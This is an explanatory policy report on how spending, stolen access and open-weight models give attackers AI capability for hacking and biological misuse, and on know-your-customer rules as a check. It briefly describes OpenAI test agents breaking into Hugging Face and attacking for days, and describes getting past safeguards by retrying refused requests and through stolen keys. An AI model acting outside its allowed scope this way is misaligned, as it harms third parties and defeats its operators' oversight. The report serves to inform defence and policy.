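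One of her examples of AI failure comes from Arkansas, where a state programme for people with disabilities began using an algorithm to calculate each person's hours of home care from a questionnaire. Many people lost a large share of their hours even though their health hadn't changed. Because the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, it made wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look.

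The Arkansas algorithm had hardly any autonomy in execution, since it only turned answers into a number, but it did more obvious harm to people than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Like the British visa cancellations, it supports the claim that AI can cause serious harm without autonomy, and counts against the claim that the danger lies only in people's intentions. The Hugging Face case involved both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. It is better evidence that autonomy creates dangers of its own, because the agents chose a target their operators had never considered and kept attacking it for days.

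| | Low autonomy in execution | High autonomy in execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intention** | Criminals used fake colleagues on a video call to steal about $25 million from Arup (misuse) | A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used agents to take data belonging to about 200 business customers of a software company (misuse) |
| **Harmless intention** | Arkansas used a faulty algorithm that cut disabled people's home care (AI failure) | OpenAI tested agents that broke into Hugging Face (AI failure and failure of human oversight) |

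## How spending on compute becomes capability

OpenAI's agents were more likely to start probing their surroundings the longer they worked, but long runs are also how agents solve hard problems. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Operators buy it by the token, so they can pay for longer runs. The argument that a human purpose is enough for AI to cause serious harm depends on AI supplying capability that people with bad intentions lack, and buying test-time compute is one of the simplest ways for them to get it.

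### What the tokens pay for

A model with a small token budget has to commit to the first approach that looks plausible. With more tokens, it can write out a plan, try a step, read the error message and change course. An agent trying to break into a server might test one weakness, find that it doesn't work and move on to the next. Budgets run to millions of tokens partly because they usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of the record of its work at every step. When that record gets too long for the model to take in, the surrounding program can replace the older parts with a summary so the work can continue.

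An operator can use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has already found, and it has more autonomy in carrying out the task. Short attempts give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to go wrong early and not recover.

### What more tokens achieved in hacking tests

In March 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests that it and the security company Irregular had each run with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Increasing the budget from 5 million tokens to 10 million therefore helps about as much as increasing it from 25 million to 50 million, although the second increase costs five times as much.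 About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Older models gained much less from large budgets because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI thinks this began to change with the models released around November 2025.

Larger budgets also let agents do longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a hacking task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the leading models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, increased this length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

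Some tasks seem to require a minimum amount of compute. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network, an agent has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

These simulated networks had no human defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of how capability grows with spending than of how often the agents would break into a well-defended company.

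### Cost per success

An attacker with a limited budget cares about what each success costs. Irregular proposed measuring this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c/p.

AISI gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Its own runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If cost is proportional to tokens, an attempt with 2 million tokens costs about $0.40. Each success then costs about $8 ($0.40/0.05) with the small budget and about $33 ($10/0.30) with the large one, because the large budget costs 25 times as much but makes success only six times as likely.

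We can fill in other budgets by assuming that each doubling adds the same amount, which in this example is about 5.4 percentage points.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | $0.30 | 2.8% | $10.85 |
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8.00 |
| 3 million | $0.60 | 8.1% | $7.36 |
| 12 million | $2.40 | 18.9% | $12.69 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | $33.33 |

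As the operator allows longer attempts, the cost per success falls at first because very short attempts rarely work. It then rises as the operator pays for longer runs that still fail, often because the agent made a fatal mistake early on or faces a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their results on difficult tasks.

Even $33 is trivial compared with what criminals have stolen in recorded attacks. If real break-ins cost about this much, the price of tokens would deter hardly anyone.

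### Many short attempts or one long one

For the price of one 50-million-token attempt, the operator could make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 25, that is about 72%, compared with 30% for the one long attempt.

This calculation is misleading because the 5% is an average over many tasks. Suppose that with 2 million tokens the agent solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 5%. After 25 attempts at every task, it will almost certainly have solved all of that tenth and none of the others, so its total is 10%, not 72%. The attempts aren't independent because whatever made the first one fail, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or a task too long for the budget, will probably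 make the next one fail too.

An agent with the large budget can do better because it can complete tasks in the second group. An agent that runs out of tokens a third of the way through "The Last Ones" will run out at about the same place on its next attempt, because it has to start again from the first step.

The better budget therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who will settle for any company can make a cheap attempt on each of a thousand and break into the easy ones, at about $8 per success in this example, but one who wants a particular ministry's files may have to pay for the long attempt. A real defender may notice the first few failures and block the way in, which would make repeated attempts on one target even less useful than the example suggests.

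McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two strategies on five tests outside hacking, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each strategy the same total number of tokens and counted ten short attempts as a success if any one succeeded.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts become better |
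|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** (medical questions) | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (expert questions) | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| **TerminalBench** (computer tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| **FrontierMath** (advanced mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** (software engineering) | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Ten short attempts did slightly better than one long attempt on the last three tests, but only near the largest budgets. With smaller budgets, one long attempt did better. Newer models also gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

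The second column of results also overstates capability, because ten attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which one was right. A hacker usually can, because the server either lets them in or doesn't, but a patient with ten different medical answers can't.

Longer attempts also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before. The study scores solutions with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On this scale, making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, provided that someone picks out the best one. An operator with plenty of money may therefore do best by paying for several attempts, each long enough to reach the hard part.

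### What a run costs

The price of a token varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models.

Some of these runs got further than others. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until about the eleventh of the 32 steps, then made no further progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leading models when Anthropic released it seven months earlier. A $1.19 run that always stops early is no use for a job that needs all 32 steps.

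On easier tasks, cheaper models can match expensive ones at a much lower cost. AISI compared two pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

Newer models have made this sort of task cheaper still. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models three times on each of 39 hacking-competition challenges, with a spending limit on each attempt. Their reported cost per solved challenge includes all three runs, so the cost per successful attempt is about a third of that figure.

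| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Reported cost per challenge solved | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | $2.10 | 94% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Flash** | $0.80 | 76% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Flash** | $2.10 | 86% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | $2.10 | 76% | $3.18 | $1.06 |

The two rows for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a small open-weight model, show that the last few successes can cost much more than the average. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added about $18 to the total bill and produced about 12 more successes. These cost about $1.53 each, more than four times the average at the lower limit.

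The table omits some of the best models because they refused the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. An operator can't get past these refusals by buying more tokens from the same company, so a seller's willingness to serve a customer can matter more than the price.

A better model can also save the operator time, which is often scarcer than money. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot was small and involved legitimate software work, but an attacker directing several agents would benefit from the same saving.

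### Work that an agent can't check

More tokens help most when an agent can find out whether it has succeeded, for example by running its code or checking whether an exploit opened a server. McFadyen and her colleagues tested this by telling models, in half of their runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by only 9 without it.

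Letting models think longer helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On FrontierMath, where models could run code, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million increased their scores by about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a more than 600-fold increase, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, added only about a third of a point. The models sometimes gave a good medical answer and then replaced it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different setup might do better, so these limits may not be permanent.

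Smaller models can even get worse when they reason for longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models on competition mathematics problems, letting them reason for up to 16,000 tokens. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell.

Laboratory science provides slow and expensive feedback, because an agent may have to wait days for the result of an experiment that somebody else carries out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had when they chose their next experiment and asked the agents to choose. The two best agents had almost identical scores, meeting only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories decided. One took about 5 minutes per task and the other about 35. They were different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra time, but it shows that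 half an hour of work needn't produce a better decision than five minutes.

Extra spending may also help less in defending a network than in attacking one. Kassianik and colleagues asked agents to investigate past break-ins using security records. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Choosing the right searches mattered more than running many. But defenders can use agents to look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them, and that work should improve with spending much as attacks do.

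### Novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons are the most important test of whether an AI subscription can replace skill, because they could kill far more people than fraud or hacking has. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

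In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people with very little laboratory experience do biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled part of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

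Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI gave no significant advantage on the main measure. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, overestimating both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further through most of the steps. The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

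The trial also provides limited evidence about whether spending more would have helped. Participants who used more tokens weren't significantly more likely to succeed at the one core task that enough people completed to allow a comparison. But even the heaviest user consumed only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than an agent gets for one small attempt in AISI's example. Token use was presumably limited by how much a person could ask, read and try out by hand in a four-hour session, which a larger token budget would not have changed.

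### What has changed since the trial

To understand why the AI group had struggled, researchers at SecureBio and RAND later examined one task that required a correct plan before any practical work (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Of the 60 people in the AI group who got far enough to request materials, 31 ended up with a plan that couldn't succeed. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

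Better planning might therefore have produced more successes, although we can't know how the other 31 would have done with a correct plan. The finding weakens the claim that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. It also means we can't use a trial of mid-2025 models to judge how much today's models would help.

Existing evidence points to a larger effect on planning and analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The tasks involved no physical work, so the results are compatible with Hong's.

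One later trial found less reason for concern but was much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes an exercise in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But there were few participants, and one was an extreme outlier. Comparing two models with each other is also a poor way to measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The exercise involved no laboratory work, but Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models, which should be more informative.

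Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of skill gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on people's inexperience. Money may also replace some of these skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to carry out a routine procedure successfully. Someone who could pay for such a robot would need less hands-on practice, but would still need the materials and a willing seller.

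### Aum Shinrikyo

Before AI, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to turn its wealth into effective biological weapons. It had trained scientists among its members and wanted to kill large numbers of people. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, it set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and focused on biological weapons. That year it sprayed a toxin from trucks near US military bases and Japan's parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

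The cult was more effective with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton spent several years studying the cult's weapons programmes, partly by interviewing members in prison. When he presented the findings, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a properly trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe, whereas biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

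Aum had the purpose and the money but not the capability, which supports the view that bad intentions alone don't produce a catastrophe. But we can't tell from its failure whether AI would have made the difference, because that depends on how much of the failure came from not knowing what to do and how much from not being able to do it. A good model could help with the missing knowledge at any hour for a few dollars, but Hong's trial suggests that being able to do the work was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

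Aum is also only one group, so its failure, though expensive, can't show that the next group would fail too. The nonproliferation organisation NTI calls Aum a key data point for assessing bioterrorism because there are so few others.

### Who gains as prices fall

A capability that only a government can afford this year may be within a criminal's budget in a few years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this by distinguishing two effects of cheaper computing. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so those already ahead improve too.

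Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Falling prices can also increase the capability a fixed budget buys when running a model. On AISI's illustrative figures, if the price of tokens fell by three quarters and each doubling of tokens still added 5.4 percentage points, the same budget would buy four times as many tokens and add 10.8 percentage points.

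| Spending per attempt | Success rate before the price cut | Success rate after the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 5% | 16% |
| $2.50 | 19% | 30% |
| $10.00 | 30% | 41% |

A 30% chance of success now costs $2.50 instead of $10 (the access effect), and an attacker who still spends $10 now has a 41% chance (the performance effect). Everyone gains 11 percentage points, so the gap between the richest and poorest attackers' chances stays the same.

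Whether that gap matters depends on the target. If a hospital's defences don't change, an attacker only has to be good enough to get past them, even if a richer attacker could do it more reliably. In that case, the access effect is the main danger. If the defender also uses AI and outspends the attacker, the performance effect may keep the defender ahead. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who could use the time before others catch up to strengthen defences. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

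For a few years, almost everybody could use the same quality of AI for about a dollar a day. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that this was ending, because users with more money could now pay for more test-time compute and get better answers. That should favour states and organised criminals over lone attackers, at least for tasks where extra spending greatly improves the results.

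Ord also suggested that open-weight models might become less dangerous if they need a huge amount of computing to do anything impressive, because people who download them for free still have to pay to run them. The argument was reasonable, but prices as low as DeepSeek's have weakened it. The $85 that buys one run of Opus 4.6 would buy about 70 runs of the same size with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model's lack of ability now limits users more than its price does, and open-weight models trail the leaders by only months.

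Ord's argument about regulation has held up better. Some laws single out models that took a lot of computing to train. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By Ord's rule of thumb, increasing test-time compute tenfold is worth about as much as multiplying training compute by 10⁰·⁷, or about five. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ if its user gave it 10,000 times as much computing for a task. Ord notes that many methods stop working long before that, so the rule describes what might be possible with good engineering rather than what anyone can do with any model.

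*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a view emerging among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine first but are not enough on their own. Ord explains that a training threshold applies to a model, while a limit on test-time compute would have to apply to how someone uses it. Before anyone uses a model, a regulator can ask its developer how much compute went into it. But someone has to monitor the machines running the model to find out that a customer has just used 50 million tokens trying to break into a hospital's computers.

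## How access is bought, rented, stolen and restricted

Someone with money and bad intentions can open an account with an AI company, run an open-weight model on rented processors, buy from a criminal service, or hire people for the work a model can't do. These routes differ in price, in who, if anyone, learns about the customer, and in who can stop them.

| Route | What the customer pays | Who can see the customer | Who can cut them off |
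|---|---|---|---|
| **Account with an AI company** | A subscription or a price per token | The company, which can also read the requests | The company |
| **Open-weight model on rented processors** | Rent for the processors, as the model is free | The cloud provider, which sees the payments but not usually the requests | The cloud provider, though the customer keeps the model |
| **Criminal service** | Whatever the seller charges | The seller, while the AI company sees only the victim's account | The AI company or the victim, by cancelling the stolen credentials |
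| **Hired people** | Wages or fees | The people hired and any go-between | Anyone who refuses the work or reports it |

### Paying for a model or for people

An account with the company that runs a leading model is the easiest way to use it, and even a long hacking run costs less than $100. This route is also the most exposed to detection, because the company can read the customer's requests and compare them with activity on other accounts.

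The developer of an open-weight model can't see what someone does with it after downloading it. If that person rents processors from a cloud provider, the provider knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally look at what a customer's software is doing.

Running a model this privately can cost more than paying by the token. AISI's figure of $1.19 for a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro is based on the prices of DeepSeek's own service, where many customers share the machines and DeepSeek can see their requests. Someone who rents processors privately pays for them even when they are idle. If a suitable server cost $20 an hour, a week would cost $3,360. That might put off a hobbyist, but not the criminal groups that have stolen millions.

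People usually cost more than models. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into AISI's simulated company network, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. An agent's attempt costs about $85, but the agent often fails, so the real difference is smaller. An attacker may still need people to move stolen money or do laboratory work, and those people learn something about the plan. Whoever hires them can divide the work so that none of them understands the plan, as in the invented blackmail plot, where the contractors thought they were helping with a surprise party. Or the employer may need only one willing person, as Mali's intelligence service apparently did.

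### Stealing someone else's access

Software usually connects to a commercial model with a key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense. Thieves also look for models that people run on their own servers and have left open to the internet. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* reports that in January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models.

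In October 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec described a tool that takes over exposed AI models and makes them carry out attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent it their complete instructions, apparently believing it was a real model. They told it to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and login credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

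The attackers therefore wanted a stolen model to carry out their aims largely on its own. The model's owner would pay for the computing, and the attackers would have no account of their own for an AI company to ban.

Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the findings show what the attackers were trying to do but not how often they succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of decoys that recorded almost 10,000 attempted attacks, and reports that attackers were using exposed AI services to run hacking agents against other organisations. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to this threat.

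Thieves can also sell stolen access to people who wouldn't know how to steal it. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to make forbidden content with Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that the company was naming the main developers of the group's tools in a lawsuit.

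Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in Storm-2139: creators who developed the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the content. The scheme provided access to the models and bypassed their safeguards, so customers did not need to know how to steal a key or defeat a safeguard. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, it also came with detailed instructions for making illicit material, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

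Theft also lets attackers use AI they couldn't afford. A stolen key with $5,000 of credit would pay for about 58 of AISI's $85 runs. The French-speaking hacktivist described by Anthropic ran attacks for a month entirely on stolen accounts. Ord's argument that expensive AI favours states and organised criminals over lone attackers therefore holds only if lone attackers have to pay.

Stolen access has limits. A stolen key stops working once its owner or the AI company notices the theft and cancels the key. Many exposed servers probably run small models that would be little use in a difficult attack, so the number of servers is a poor measure of how much capability there is to steal.

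### Bans, monitoring and vetted access

An AI company can close an attacker's account, but the attacker may come back with a new or stolen one. The company also has to recognise the attacker first, which is getting harder. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to the Chinese espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, although the campaign used only about as many hacking techniques as medium-risk actors did. The campaign was so dangerous because the attackers had built software around the model to link the stages of the attack. As more attackers build such software, Anthropic expects their requests to the model to reveal less about how dangerous the attackers are.

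Because attackers are rare among customers, even an accurate monitoring system can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers, and its system flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest customers. If the company bans everyone it flags, it will ban about 111 honest customers for each attacker. It can investigate before it bans anyone, but an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

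Another approach is to decide in advance who can use the most dangerous abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two forms of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

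Vetting customers is useful because a security tester and a criminal may send the same request. But it makes approved organisations' credentials more valuable to thieves, and a dishonest employee could misuse access their employer obtained honestly. Vetting also relies on Fable's safeguards, because anyone who got past them would have the abilities of the same underlying model.

### Know-your-customer rules

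AI companies can't ban or vet someone who runs an open-weight model on rented processors. A know-your-customer rule, similar to those banks already follow, could require the cloud provider to check who that person is.

Hackers were renting computers for attacks before today's hacking agents existed. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American cloud machines so that their attacks would come from American internet addresses. This made the attacks harder to detect because the National Security Agency isn't allowed to monitor American networks.

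In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) set out a system of checks. American cloud providers would have to:

- find out whether each customer is a "U.S. person", along with anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it
- collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses
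- verify foreign customers' identities before opening their accounts
- keep the records for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it
- make sure that foreign companies reselling their services carry out the same checks
- report transactions in which a foreign person could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks

Commerce could also restrict or prohibit service to particular foreign people or countries. Each restriction could last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). Wilful violations of the rules could bring up to 20 years in prison.

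The proposal would have left several gaps. The rules would not have applied to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were all U.S. persons, so an American criminal could have avoided them. They covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, which probably excludes a company that only sells answers from its own model. The special reporting duty concerned training, so nobody would have had to report a customer who used an existing model to attack a hospital. The identity checks were broader and would have applied to foreign customers whatever they planned to do with the machines, even on a free trial.

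Commerce doesn't appear to have put the proposal into effect. As of February 2026, a record of the proposal's official notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2024), listed no effective date or matching final rule.

Members of Congress have tried to introduce similar requirements. A bill that Josh Gottheimer drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 11 January, would require cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers and to tell intelligence agencies if a customer was associated with foreign entities specified in the bill. Commerce would have to ban any such customer it found using the service for cyberattacks. It would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

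Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on the subject in June but described it differently. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, but it quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill would require them to verify users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* supports Moolenaar's description, reporting that the bill's text requires know-your-customer rules.

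The House has gone further with another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which it passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports at the time, and the bill would let it regulate remote access to controlled technology. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the bill was then awaiting action by a Senate committee.

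In November 2026 Commerce introduced its own rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

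This know-your-customer duty is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. An attacker can run a large open-weight model on a few eight-chip servers, well below the threshold. Criminals based in most other countries wouldn't be covered even if they rented thousands of chips.

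### Open-weight models and the hardware they need

Open-weight models are the main weakness of any system that relies on AI companies to control access. The safeguards that developers train into these models offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

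AISI also warned that the estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than their predecessors. A first indication came later in July from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models.

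| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32** | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| **Score for developing exploits** | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. In the exploit test, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The leading models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment was preliminary, but the one complete run suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once someone had given it a way in.

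Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about three months old at the time, so these results are consistent with a gap of 4 to 7 months. If the gap stays about that size, restricting a closed model delays many attackers by about half a year but doesn't permanently keep its abilities from them. The delay helps most when defenders fix their software before it ends. A hospital that takes a year to do so gains much less.

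Supporters of know-your-customer rules can reply that an open-weight model still needs hardware. Someone who wants to run hundreds of agents at once will probably have to rent it, so cloud providers could identify people whom AI companies can't. The operator in Taiwan who used modified local models had too little computing power, which suggests that hardware can limit an attacker who doesn't rent enough.

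Falling prices weaken this reply, especially if a rule applies only to large customers. Suppose cloud providers had to check anyone who spent more than $10,000 a month. If privately rented machines cost as little per token as the services in AISI's comparison, an attacker could pay for about 217 long runs a month with GLM-5.2, or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, without being checked. If prices halved, the attacker could pay for twice as many. A threshold based on processing power has a similar weakness, because a more efficient model can do more work on the same chips.

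The 2024 proposal had no minimum spend, so it would still have covered foreign customers as prices fell. But they could have avoided the checks by using false identities, buying their own machines or renting from a foreign provider that the rules didn't cover. They could also have used somebody else's machines, as the attackers in the Symantec case tried to do. Cloud checks are therefore more promising against people who want to train a large model or run a very large number of agents than against a small group that needs only one or two servers.

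### Costs to privacy and honest users

These checks would affect ordinary customers most. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign student renting a server for a class project would have to provide much the same information as a suspected hacker. The provider would have to protect the records, but someone could still steal them. A record linking a server to a name and home address could endanger a dissident who rents an American server to publish anonymously.

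The proposal was also meant to make it easier for law enforcement to request these records. Gottheimer's office says American companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government, and presents this as an obstacle to reporting foreign adversaries. The prohibition also protects honest customers, and voluntary reporting could weaken that protection if companies reported people on weak evidence.

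Smaller cloud providers might struggle with the cost of a checking programme, which a large company can spread over millions of customers. Slack and colleagues note that providers would have to certify their programmes every year, and that Commerce asked whether small businesses would find it harder to set one up. If small providers left the market, honest customers would have fewer providers to choose from.

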